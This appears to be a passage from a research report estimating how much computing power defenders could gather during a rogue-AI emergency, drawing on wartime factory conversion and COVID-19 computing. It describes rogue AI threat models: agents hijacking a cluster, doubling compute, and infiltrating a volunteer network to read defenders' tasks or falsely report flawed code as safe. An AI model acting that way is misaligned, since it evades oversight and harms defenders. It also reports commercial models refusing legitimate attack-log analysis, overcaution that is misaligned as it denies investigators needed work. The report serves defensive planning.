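The Covenant run used a program called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to accept. It tests some updates by measuring the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying each one. It also compares the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps catch participants who copy others' work. Before averaging, the system rescales unusually large updates so that no single participant can dominate.

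This catches updates that are useless or crudely harmful, but it would be much less likely to catch one that improves the model overall while teaching it to ignore a particular kind of attack. Participants in Covenant also hold the full weights, so one compromised site could leak the model. *Agora* avoids this by giving each participant only part of the model, but someone who controlled enough participants could still interfere with training. Defenders should therefore train only at sites they have checked, and use the others for work such as scanning public code.

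### Whether a crisis needs a large training run

Defenders probably wouldn't need to train a large new model in the first month. They would already have strong models, and a new one would also need data, further training and safety tests before anyone could rely on it.

If the defenders did need a training run, one site might be enough. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or one every 1.3 days if run one after another. At Epoch's estimated training speed for that site, repeating Grok 4's run would take about 19 days. Colossus 2 is larger, and clearing other work from part of it would be much simpler than joining dozens of unfamiliar sites.

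Defenders are more likely to want to adapt an existing model, for example to recognize the rogue AI's methods. They could freeze the model's weights and train a small set of additional ones, which greatly reduces the data that sites have to exchange. They could also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the machine time and is easy to divide among sites. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes helped generate attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights.

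Defenders could copy this arrangement, with one trusted cluster updating the weights and many sites where the model practices on software flaws. The cluster would have to send out new weights regularly, and sending a terabyte takes about 27 minutes at 5 gigabits a second, but the practice sites can use weights that are a few updates old. These sites would hold the full model, so this works only where its developer trusts the operators.

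A large new training run would make more sense if the conflict lasted for months, or if defenders concluded the rogue AI had tampered with their existing models. They would then do best to start on the largest clean cluster they could get and add campuses that already have fast private links to it.

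## What wartime factory conversion shows about speed

No government has redirected a large share of its country's commercial computing. The nearest precedent on that scale is the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, when carmakers stopped making cars and built tanks and bombers. Production of most types of munitions peaked about two years after Pearl Harbor, and preparation had begun well before the attack.

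### From trial orders to peak output

In the late 1930s, Congress let the military place "educational orders", small contracts through which companies learned to make a weapon before it was needed in large numbers. Winchester estimated that one of these orders let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026). In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, about as many as the United States had built since 1903 (*The Army Air Forces in World War II*, ibiblio).

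Carmakers were reluctant to convert because their sales were recovering from the Depression and the government had little power to force them. In April 1941 they agreed to cut production by 20%, which officials later replaced with a mandatory 43% cut.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1940 | Roosevelt calls for 50,000 planes |
| August 1941 | Cuts in car production begin |
| December 1941 | Pearl Harbor; war work already takes about 15% of industrial production |
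| February 1942 | Carmakers build their last civilian cars |
| July 1942 | 95% of the car industry is on defense work |
| Late 1943 | Most kinds of munitions reach peak output |

Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and gave it power over factories and raw materials. At its first meeting, the board ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars once they had filled their January quotas. Ford built its last civilian V-8 on February 10, according to The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* gives February 22 as the date the whole industry stopped, and describes workers breaking huge machines out of their foundations with jackhammers.

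The 95% figure covers what the companies were working on, not what they had finished. In July 1942, Ford's new bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, had more than 22,000 workers but hadn't completed a bomber.

### Willow Run

Ford built Willow Run from scratch to make B-24 bombers on an assembly line, at a planned rate of about one an hour. Most of the dates below come from a *Chronology* of the plant. The output figures come from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* and History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

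| Date | Months since the decision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | 0 | The Army sends Ford a letter of intent |
| April 1941 | 2 | Ford breaks ground |
| September 1942 | 19 | First bomber |
| December 1942 | 22 | 56 bombers finished so far |
| January 1943 | 23 | 37 in the month |
| All of 1943 | 23–34 | About 105 a month on average |
| March 1944 | 37 | One every 63 minutes |
| August 1944 | 42 | 428 in the month |

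So Ford needed about three years to get close to the planned rate. The *Chronology* puts peak production in March 1944 and History of War puts it in August, perhaps because they differ in how they count the kits of parts Ford sent to other plants. Ford later aimed for 650 bombers a month, but The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that the government cut its order just as that rate seemed possible.

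Forecasts for Willow Run's output were too optimistic. In February 1943 Ford expected to build 20 bombers a day by the end of the year, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). The plant finished its 1,000th bomber in November and had completed 1,315 by the end of December, which is at most about 10 a day. Time reported that a War Production Board official had also predicted 500 a month by the next snowfall.

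Many of the delays started outside the plant. The Army kept changing the bomber's design, and more than 10,000 workers left in about half a year, half of them for the armed forces. Workers also had nowhere to live, and in August 1942 police evicted some who were camping near the plant. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, and the first family apartments in August. Ford agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to other manufacturers. By June 1944 the plant had a third fewer workers than a year earlier, although it was making far more bombers.

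In the meantime, companies that already made aircraft supplied nearly all the bombers. The Army and Navy accepted 2,615 heavy bombers in 1942, according to ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, so Willow Run's 56 were about 2% of the total.

### Why priority ratings stopped working

The War Production Board freed factories by limiting or banning civilian products. ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of an official history from 1946, counts about 350 orders that limited or prohibited specific products, most of them issued in 1942. A company that could no longer make refrigerators had to find war work to stay in business.

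The government used priority ratings, the forerunners of today's DO and DX ratings, to decide who got materials first. The ratings began as A, B and C, each with ten grades. But an official who gave every contract the top rating, A-1, couldn't be blamed if one was late. Contractors could then pass their rating on to their suppliers.

Soon almost everything was rated A-1. In November 1941 officials split that rating into ten grades, and later added AA and AAA above them. The changes helped only until the new top grades filled up too.

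The basic problem was that a rating gave an order a place in line but didn't limit how much anyone could order. If a mill made 100 tons of steel a month and had top-rated orders for 150, it couldn't use the ratings to decide which 50 tons should wait. In the first half of 1942, the military and other war agencies signed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the economy had produced in its best previous year. Officials came to call a rating a "hunting license" because it let a company look for steel but didn't guarantee there was any. Scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly that summer and fall when materials ran out, according to ibiblio's *Full Tide of War*.

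The Board first tried to decide each factory's share itself. Its Production Requirements Plan made some 30,000 plants report their orders and stocks every quarter, which produced more paperwork than the staff could handle. The Controlled Materials Plan replaced it and covered only steel, copper and aluminum. As Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain, it worked in four steps:

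1. Each agency that bought war goods estimated how much of the three metals it needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its quantity among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed shares on to their suppliers, along with a number that worked like a ration ticket at the mills.

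For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of ordinary carbon steel, but the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted them about 17 million, possibly to press the mills to produce more. Agencies could still exaggerate their needs, but the allotments now limited how much steel they could promise their contractors.

The Board announced the plan in November 1942. It took effect partly on April 1, 1943, and fully on July 1, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943). Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect it took so long because few people with the right experience would move to Washington.

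### How much credit government direction deserves

In the traditional account, the Controlled Materials Plan was the turning point in wartime production. Munitions output rose by nearly 80% between 1942 and 1943, and the writer Eliot Janeway credited the plan with getting large amounts of weaponry to the front.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead and found that munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Growth sped up in January 1942 for most kinds of munitions and slowed around the end of 1943, and they found no clear boost from the plan in their tests. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush because the government offered good profits, and companies and workers hurried to earn them. On this view, the early delays were mostly the time it takes to build factories.

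Their timing evidence convincingly counters the claim that the plan caused the surge. It is much less informative about government direction in general, because the government was also buying the weapons, paying for many of the factories and banning civilian goods. The ban on cars came within weeks of Pearl Harbor, so its effect is hard to separate from those of patriotism and money. Wanek gives the ban more credit because carmakers kept making cars as long as conversion was voluntary. Historians broadly agree that the priority ratings failed, whatever they think of the replacement.

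### Ventilators in 2020

Carmakers converted much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they made an existing product in existing buildings. General Motors (GM) worked with Ventec Life Systems, which already had a ventilator design. GM found suppliers for hundreds of parts in little more than a week, according to IndyCar's *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020). General Motors (2020) says the first ventilators reached hospitals a month after the two companies' first phone call.

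Large quantities took longer. The federal order was for 30,000 ventilators. The early schedule called for just over 600 in April, nearly half by the end of June and the rest by the end of August. The companies finished on August 31, after 154 days. Ford had also completed 50,000 by then, according to CBS News' *GM, Ford Complete US Contracts To Build Breathing Machines* (2020).

GM therefore planned to have about 2% of the order ready after roughly a month. Michigan Public (2020) noted that the final deliveries would come well after the expected peak of the pandemic, though they could still fill the national stockpile.

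### Accelerators and assembly lines

Accelerators don't need retooling. A chip that generates videos in the morning can run a defensive model in the afternoon if the owner already has the software. The closest equivalent to retooling is moving a model to unfamiliar chips, which can take weeks. The best wartime comparison is probably the truck, which the Army could take straight from civilian production lines. Willow Run took 19 months to produce its first bomber, but that is a poor guide to how long it takes to clear commercial work from a cluster.

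In other ways, the wartime planners had an easier job:

- **They had more time.** Carmakers were still finishing civilian cars two months after Pearl Harbor. If the emergency had lasted only a month, it would have ended before they converted.
- **They could add capacity.** The floor space for making aircraft grew perhaps twelvefold during the war, according to ibiblio's *The Production Record*. The world's running AI compute probably grows only about 8% in a month.
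- **The enemy couldn't enter the factories through a network.** German submarines could sink oil tankers, but Germany couldn't take over an assembly line in Detroit or send a Pittsburgh mill a convincing A-1 order. A rogue AI might be able to do the equivalent of both.

Priority inflation could happen with compute for the same reason it happened with steel. If three agencies each place a top-rated (DX) order for 500 of a cloud company's 1,000 servers, the rating no longer determines who gets them. Giving each agency a fixed number of chip-hours would work better, and the Commerce Department could use its power to set capacity aside to provide the chip-hours to divide among them. The wartime plan took eight months to introduce, so officials would need to write the rules and choose the staff before an emergency. But they would deal with far fewer companies than the wartime planners did.

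A compute plan would also have to deal with waste faster. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies distributed only 93% of the carbon steel they had been allotted. Unlike leftover steel, unused computing time can't be saved for later, so agencies should lose any servers they leave idle for more than a few minutes.

Converted factories also faced bottlenecks outside the plant, and redirected AI computing power would too. Willow Run lacked housing for its workers, which more floor space wouldn't have fixed. Similarly, more accelerators won't clear the open-source maintainers' backlog. The official history also describes locomotive factories that switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Defenders would repeat this mistake if they took machines from companies that were using them to fix their own software.

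To handle constant design changes, the Army let factories keep building a standard plane and sent the finished planes to separate centers, which added whatever each theater of war needed. Defenders could similarly load one tested AI model everywhere and adapt its instructions and tools for each hospital or bank, instead of repeatedly loading new weights onto thousands of servers.

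## What the computing response to COVID-19 showed in 2020

The response to COVID-19 is a closer precedent than the wartime factories, because it put existing computers to a new use. In March 2020, two efforts began using large numbers of machines for research on the virus. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave scientists free access to supercomputers and commercial clouds. Folding@home, a project founded in 2000, used volunteers' home computers.

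### From first talks to a first project in 15 days

Several organizations were already offering researchers computing power separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF) offered its supercomputers on March 5, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had their own programs. Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, wanted scientists to have one place to apply for all these machines. The dates below come from *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), whose authors all helped set up or run the consortium.

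| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 11–12 | IBM and other supercomputing groups start discussing a joint effort |
| March 14–15 | IBM takes the idea to the Energy Department's national laboratories |
| March 17 | Gil takes it to the White House |
| March 19 | Organizers ask to use an existing NSF system for handling requests |
| March 22 | The system is ready, and the president announces the consortium |
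| March 23 | The website opens |
| March 24 | The first proposal arrives |
| March 26 | The first project starts |

The members agreed to a simple statement of intent rather than signing formal legal agreements with one another. Under it, they would provide machines and expertise for free, take part at their own risk and not hold one another liable. They had little to negotiate because no money changed hands and the research was public.

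The organizers also relied mostly on existing administrative arrangements. NSF's system already handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year, so they could adapt it in three days. Many of the machines belonged to government laboratories and universities that were accustomed to outside users.

Each proposal went through three steps:

1. Scientists judged its likely benefit, whether the method would work, whether it needed a supercomputer and whether the team knew how to use one.
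2. A second group, which included representatives of the machines' owners, matched it to a system. Researchers could ask for one they already knew.
3. The researcher signed the host site's usual agreement, and its staff opened an account.

The first two steps took one to two days, according to NERSC, an Energy Department computing center. The organizers expected the third to be slow because it was the only one that required signatures, but it typically took just another day or two. Staff at the host sites put these requests first. A researcher could start within about four days of applying. But the reviewers favored teams with supercomputing experience, so the four-day figure is a poor guide to how soon defenders could start if they still had to port their software.

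### Capacity offered and capacity used

At launch, members of the COVID-19 HPC Consortium offered access to over 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). By November 2020 the total had reached 600 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). The COVID-19 consortium eventually had 43 members and over 50,000 GPUs, and supported more than 115 projects.

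This was a small fleet by today's standards. Over half of the GPUs were in Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Each of Summit's GPUs had about an eighth of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit AI calculations. If all 50,000 GPUs had been as fast as Summit's, they would have equaled roughly 6,000 H100s, or a quarter of JUPITER.

The totals count the computing power that scientists could apply to use, which was sometimes a whole machine and sometimes only part of one. The consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists Summit in the United States at its full 200 petaflops, a third of the total. It lists Fugaku in Japan at only about 89 of its 537 petaflops, the share its owners made available a year before the machine was due to open.

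No figure for total use appears to exist. Brase and colleagues explain that the organizers had no time to connect members to a shared accounting system, which would have recorded it. Two partial figures suggest that the projects used a small share:

- **Summit.** By about June 2020, 14 projects had used over 3 million GPU-hours, according to Nvidia figures in VentureBeat. Summit has 27,648 GPUs, so this was about four and a half days of the whole machine, or roughly 6% of its time since the consortium's launch.
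- **Cori.** By November, NERSC had allotted 1.4 million node-hours (a node is one server) on its Cori supercomputer to consortium projects, Berkeley Lab reported. Cori had about 12,000 nodes, so this was around five days of the whole machine, or 2% of seven months. The projects may have used less than their allotment.

In the terms used for defensive compute, the 600 petaflops were closer to nominal compute than to applied compute. The hosts had other users, so the rest of each machine wasn't necessarily idle. The scientists may also have had only a limited number of calculations ready. NERSC doubled its original allotment for COVID-19 work, which suggests it could find more computing time when projects needed it.

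Help from engineers could be more useful than extra machines. A team at the University of California, Riverside, planned to use 800,000 GPU-hours on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's engineers packaged the team's code in less than a week and helped fix a bug, after which the same work needed 300,000 GPU-hours. Without the fix, the team would have needed 2.7 times as many GPUs to finish in the same time.

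### How Folding@home divided its work

Folding@home simulates how proteins move. A single long simulation is hard to split among computers because each step depends on the one before, so the project runs many short simulations from different starting shapes. Researchers combine the results into a map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it changes from one to another.

Each short piece is called a work unit. A volunteer's computer downloads one, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. It doesn't need to contact the servers or other volunteers' computers in between.

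Choosing good starting shapes takes preparation. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, describe running several rounds of exploratory simulations, using each round to decide where to start the next, and then sending a varied set of shapes to the volunteers. For the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, the exploratory rounds ran on Microsoft's cloud and cost about $70,000. Conventional simulations would have cost well over $3 million to capture the same movements, according to Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*.

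### A million volunteers' computers

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. The NSF article *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* (Wondwossen) gives 4.5 million volunteers, possibly because that figure includes people who had joined but weren't active.

Zimmerman and colleagues estimate that the network peaked at 1.01 exaflops, about five times Summit's peak. They counted the roughly 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores that took part within three days, then multiplied each count by a deliberately low speed. GPUs provided about 94% of the total. The estimate converts GPU speeds into their CPU equivalent, and without that conversion the total would be about 0.53 exaflops.

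Folding@home's *Project Timeline* gives a higher figure, about 1.5 exaflops, for March 25. The project's website counts machines over a longer period, which probably explains much of the difference. Both methods count a computer that ran for an hour the same as one that ran throughout, so the figures measure capacity better than they measure work done.

### Why many of the volunteers had to wait

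Volunteers soon complained that their computers had no work to do. Accounts of the cause differ. Joe_H, an administrator on the project's forum, wrote in the thread *Wuhan Corona Virus / COVID-19 / SARS-CoV-2* that work units hadn't run out, but the servers couldn't hand them out fast enough. Gregory Bowman, the project's director, said that it had run out of simulations and that returning data had overloaded the servers, according to IPS News. Hackaday (2020) quotes a forum moderator who blamed a "work unit shortage" on a roughly 20-fold rise in demand. The moderator wrote that the number of people trying to help quadrupled each time the team doubled its servers.

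The servers were probably the first limit, and prepared simulations ran short as more volunteers joined. The evidence that scientists couldn't keep up is weaker, although Hackaday points out that experts had to prepare the work units and interpret the results. Faster computing also helped them prepare better work units, because results that had taken weeks or months came back in days and the team could decide sooner what to simulate next.

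At first, Bowman thought the strain on the servers was a bug. The team couldn't simply buy more servers, because most of its grants didn't cover equipment. Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD helped, and NSF made an emergency grant. The university's IT staff helped manage the servers, according to the Washington University School of Medicine.

Defenders could run into the same problem if thousands of machines sent one coordinator requests for packages to scan. They could avoid most of it by building and testing the coordinator in advance, which would cost very little compared with the accelerators left idle.

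### What the research contributed

Volunteers' computers simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, a very large amount given that a typical dataset covers a few millionths of a second for one protein. Zimmerman and colleagues found more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that appear only when a protein moves and where a drug might attach. Their simulations also showed the spike protein opening much wider than in earlier images, and later laboratory experiments confirmed this.

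Folding@home also joined COVID Moonshot, an international attempt to develop a patent-free drug. Researchers normally limit the most accurate calculations of how well a drug binds to its target to a few dozen candidates at a time. Using the volunteers' computers, the team screened tens of thousands. As of 2023, the resulting compounds were still being prepared for clinical trials.

The consortium's projects had produced over 70 papers, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. Some had practical uses during the pandemic. One team's forecasts of demand for hospital beds appeared on a California government website. Researchers at Duke University simulated how patients with different lungs could share a ventilator, and applied for emergency approval of their method. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three existing drugs that reduced the infectivity of the live virus.

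Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care could have helped soonest, but were less successful than those on basic biology. Many of the patient-care teams had little experience with supercomputers, couldn't easily get patient data and had weak links to doctors and emergency agencies. This assessment is credible partly because it comes from the consortium's leaders, who had reason to emphasize its successes.

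Computers also produced drug candidates much faster than laboratories could test them. A team at Mount Sinai in New York made 35 billion predictions about pairs of drugs and picked about 10 pairs, which then needed laboratory tests. Extra computing could improve the choice of pairs, but it couldn't replace the tests.

### The costs to staff and other research

The National Science and Technology Council found that diverting machines and people to the pandemic had delayed other scientific projects. It warned that this could damage the country's long-term competitiveness, but gave no figures for the delays.

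The improvised arrangements also greatly increased the staff's workload. Bowman told NSF's writer that six hours of uninterrupted sleep was "a record". People can work like that for a few weeks, but an effort that depends on it becomes fragile in a longer emergency.

Brase and colleagues wanted several things in place before the next crisis, including standing staff to handle proposals, agreements with health agencies and permission to use government supercomputers. Their experience led to the proposal for a permanent computing reserve.

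The consortium relied on voluntary contributions, and the companies' gifts were small compared with what defenders might ask for. Google and Amazon each set aside $20 million in cloud credits for work on COVID-19. The Riverside team's bug fix saved 500,000 GPU-hours and $500,000, which implies a price of about $1 per GPU-hour. At that price, $20 million would rent about 2,300 GPUs for a year. Renting a million H100-equivalents for a week, at the hourly price of $3 used earlier, would cost 25 times as much as either gift.

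Some of the donated capacity was also easy to give because it was idle. Washington University installed Folding@home on campus desktops that had been unused since staff began working from home, and Nvidia ran it during spare time on its own 20,000-GPU system. These donations are good evidence that owners will lend idle machines in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that a cloud company would take machines from paying customers in 2026, when computing power is in short supply.

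### How a rogue AI emergency would differ

The consortium could move quickly partly because it supported only open, publishable work. Companies couldn't use it for confidential drug research, which Brase and colleagues think probably reduced its impact on treatments. Defenders working with private data or closed models would have to settle the confidentiality and liability terms that the consortium skipped, so they could expect similarly short delays mainly for open work, such as scanning public code.

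Both efforts also had work that suited their machines. Consortium projects ran on the systems that matched their needs, and the full 600 petaflops never had to work as one computer. Code scanning can be divided just as easily, but a leading AI model is far too big for a gaming computer, so volunteers could at most run small open-weight models.

Unlike a virus, a rogue AI could volunteer its own computers to a network set up to defend against it. The AI would be hard to keep out if the network protected volunteers' anonymity, as Folding@home does. It could then read the tasks to learn which software the defenders were checking, or report that a flawed program was safe. Defenders could send each task to three computers and compare the answers, but this would cut their capacity by two-thirds and still fail if the AI controlled two of the three. The AI could also flood the servers with requests,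 as volunteers did by accident in 2020.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the organizers in 2020 spent the first 12 days finding members and setting up an application process. Defenders who had done this in advance would wait only the few days between requesting access and getting it, and they could avoid most of that wait by keeping working accounts on the machines they expected to use.

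## Estimating usable compute by hour, day, week and month

An estimate of usable compute combines separate judgments about each factor in the formula for applied compute. The table gives a low, central and high value for each factor. Here y counts only machines that operators have released and cleared by the stated time.

| Input | One hour | One day | One week | One month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
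| N, running stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 31 / 36 / 42 | 31 / 36 / 42 | 31 / 36 / 42 | 33 / 39 / 45 | Inferred from chip sales and installation delays |
| r, lawfully reachable | 2 / 10 / 30% | 5 / 25 / 50% | 20 / 45 / 72% | 40 / 65 / 85% | Assumed, using legal deadlines and chip locations |
| y, idle or released, and cleared | 1 / 3 / 10% | 5 / 12 / 30% | 10 / 22 / 40% | 15 / 28 / 50% | Idle part inferred from a few clusters, the rest assumed |
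| k, able to run the software | 20 / 50 / 80% | 20 / 50 / 80% | 25 / 55 / 80% | 40 / 70 / 85% | Inferred from the chips that leading models already use |
| e, efficiency after the move | 50 / 80 / 90% | 50 / 80 / 90% | 50 / 75 / 90% | 50 / 75 / 90% | Measured for single programs, assumed for whole fleets |

The central values assume that a few large owners agree quickly and that defenders use several developers' models, each on chips where it already runs. Efficiency falls slightly after the first day because defenders start using less familiar machines.

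The central case after one day works out as follows:

1. Defenders can lawfully reach 25% of 36 million H100-equivalents, or 9 million.
2. Operators have freed and cleared 12% of those, or 1.08 million.
3. Half of the free machines can run the software, which leaves 540,000.
4. At 80% efficiency, those do the work of 432,000.

The same multiplication gives the other cells:

| Time after the alarm | Low | Central | High |
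|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 600 | 43,000 | 0.9 million |
| One day | 8,000 | 430,000 | 4.5 million |
| One week | 78,000 | 1.5 million | 8.7 million |
| One month | 400,000 | 3.7 million | 15 million |

In the central case, defenders have about 0.1% of the running stock after an hour and just under 10% after a month. The estimate for the first hour is much more uncertain. Its high figure is about 1,500 times its low one, compared with 37 times for the month. The high case for the month assumes that operators cut consumer services heavily.

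These totals are amount (a) in the formula, the compute that is ready to use. Amount (b), the work defenders have ready for it, may be much smaller.

### Two ways of organizing the defense

In the first scenario, the five leading developers defend with their own models on the machines they already use. They hold about 40% of the running stock and use roughly half of that for research they can pause. In the second scenario, a government with no prior agreements assembles capacity from companies that haven't prepared.

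Estimating amount (b) for either one takes some guesswork. For scale, *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with around 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours. If each agent wrote 60 tokens a second without pausing, that would take about 10,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's cautious rate. The scenario below assumes that the developers together can organize twice that much defensive work in the first hour and ten times as much within a day.

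| Developers' own fleets | r | y | k | e | Compute ready (a) | Work ready (b) | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 40% | 5% | 85% | 90% | 550,000 | 20,000 | Prepared tasks |
| One day | 40% | 30% | 85% | 90% | 3.3 million | 100,000 | Prepared tasks and tools |
| One week | 40% | 40% | 85% | 90% | 4.4 million | 400,000 | Reviewers, and access to networks |
| One month | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 5.1 million | 1 million | Owners who must install fixes |

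| Unprepared government | r | y | k | e | Compute ready (a) | Work ready (b) | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 450 | 1,000 | Legal authority |
| One day | 5% | 3% | 20% | 50% | 5,400 | 10,000 | Clearing machines |
| One week | 30% | 8% | 30% | 50% | 130,000 | 50,000 | Staff and tools |
| One month | 60% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 1.4 million | 300,000 | Staff and tools |

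On these assumptions, developers apply about 19 times as much compute as the government after a day and about three times as much after a month. Better legal powers would help the government most in the first hour. By the end of the first week, the government has more machines than it can use, so it would gain more from reviewers and working software than from another order for chips.

In July 2026, while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The leading commercial models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so extra capacity from those providers wouldn't have helped. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would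 usually take days. It advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

The same incident partly supports the developers' scenario. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and moved staff to security and safety work, so at least one developer will stop valuable research in response to a rogue AI incident. But OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and test its research systems, so the paused machines may not have been available for other defensive work.

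The first hour could also pass before anyone clears a machine. Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

### Why the factors depend on one another

Multiplying fleet-wide averages gives the wrong answer when the same machines score well on every factor. Suppose half of all machines are developers' research clusters and similar systems, and the other half are scattered machines with unfamiliar owners and chips.

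| Group | r | y | k | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar half | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar half | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average of the two | 45% | 30% | 55% | 18% |

Multiplying the three averages gives an estimate of 7% of the fleet, but the defenders could use 18%, because the clusters that are easiest to reach are also the easiest to free and the most compatible.

A rogue AI could reverse this. If it broke into half of the familiar machines and defenders had to disconnect them, the usable share would drop from 18% to 9%, even though the AI had entered only a quarter of the fleet. A rogue AI that started inside a developer would already be close to that developer's research clusters, and OpenAI's agents took over such a cluster.

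Some causes also lower several factors at once. The same engineers clear machines, port software and repair damaged networks, so if they are overwhelmed, y, k and e all fall. Confusion about who the attacker is would delay consent and legal orders. Smith and colleagues found that participants in the RAND exercise wanted very different responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, and in the scenario they learned which it was only after a week. Whoever the attacker was, they favored isolating data centers that might be compromised, which would reduce the compute available for defense.

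This makes the extreme cases more likely than they look. If four factors each had a one-in-ten chance of being very low, and the chances were independent, all four would be very low in one emergency out of 10,000. But if one cause, such as a widespread break-in, drove all four, they could all be very low in one emergency out of ten.

### A rogue AI that doubles its compute

How fast a rogue AI could grow is unknown, so any growth rate is an assumption. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, fears that agents could turn the internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Outside experts doubt this is feasible. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that a full escape remains hypothetical despite the break-ins of 2026.

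METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, which suggests a starting size for a rogue AI. At one H100-equivalent per agent, it would start with 1,200 H100-equivalents. The next table shows how many times as much compute the developers have, as their applied compute rises from 20,000 H100-equivalents after an hour to a million after a month.

| Rogue AI doubles every | One hour | One day | One week | One month |
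|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16 | 59 | 29 | Below 1 from day 18 |
| 1 week | 17 | 75 | 167 | 43 |
| 30 days | 17 | 81 | 284 | 417 |

The defenders' lead grows as long as they double their compute faster than the rogue AI does. In this scenario, they double it about every 10 hours on the first day, every 3 days during the rest of the first week, and every 17 days after that. A rogue AI that doubles its compute every two days falls further behind on the first day, then starts to catch up. One that doubles weekly starts to catch up only after the first week.

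The unprepared government starts with 450 H100-equivalents, compared with the rogue AI's 1,200. If the rogue AI doubles its compute every two days, the government leads by about 3 to 1 after a day.

A late alarm could do as much harm as slow mobilization. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board by July 8, and the alert that led to the investigation came on July 19. If a rogue AI doubled its compute every two days and had the same 11 days before the alarm, it would have about 54,000 H100-equivalents when the developers began to respond. The developers would have less usable compute than the AI after an hour, 1.3 times as much after a day, and less again a little over three days after the alarm. OpenAI's agents didn't grow like this, because the company's own tests determined their number.

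Steady doubling also becomes less plausible as the numbers rise. By day 18 in the original example, the rogue AI needs about 620,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Colossus 2. It would have to rent or steal accelerators in data centers, because a large model needs server-sized memory, which hijacked laptops lack. Data center operators can notice missing capacity and unpaid bills.

The calculation also leaves out the defenders' effect on the rogue AI. If the number of machines it runs on doubles every two days, that number grows by 41% a day, and shutting down 29% of them each day would cancel the growth. A few agents tracing the accounts it uses and asking data centers to close them might achieve more than a much larger number of agents scanning code.

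### The case that a small share is enough

An optimist could accept all the losses in the formula and still argue that defenders don't need much of the lawful stock. In the central case, defenders have 43,000 H100-equivalents after one hour, more than four times what the Navier-Stokes effort probably used.

The incident response at OpenAI also supports this. Experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that is 1.3 to 5 million chip-hours, or 4,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents running nonstop for two weeks. Even the high figure is about 0.04% of the world's running stock.

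Adding agents to one problem also brings diminishing returns. Fetterman quotes a rough example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents finish a job in half the time one would take, at twice the total cost. If that pattern continued, 59 times as many agents would solve a single problem less than eight times as fast. The first few thousand accelerators would then matter most, and a huge lead in computing power would help less than its size suggests. Having agents search separate software packages largely avoids this problem.

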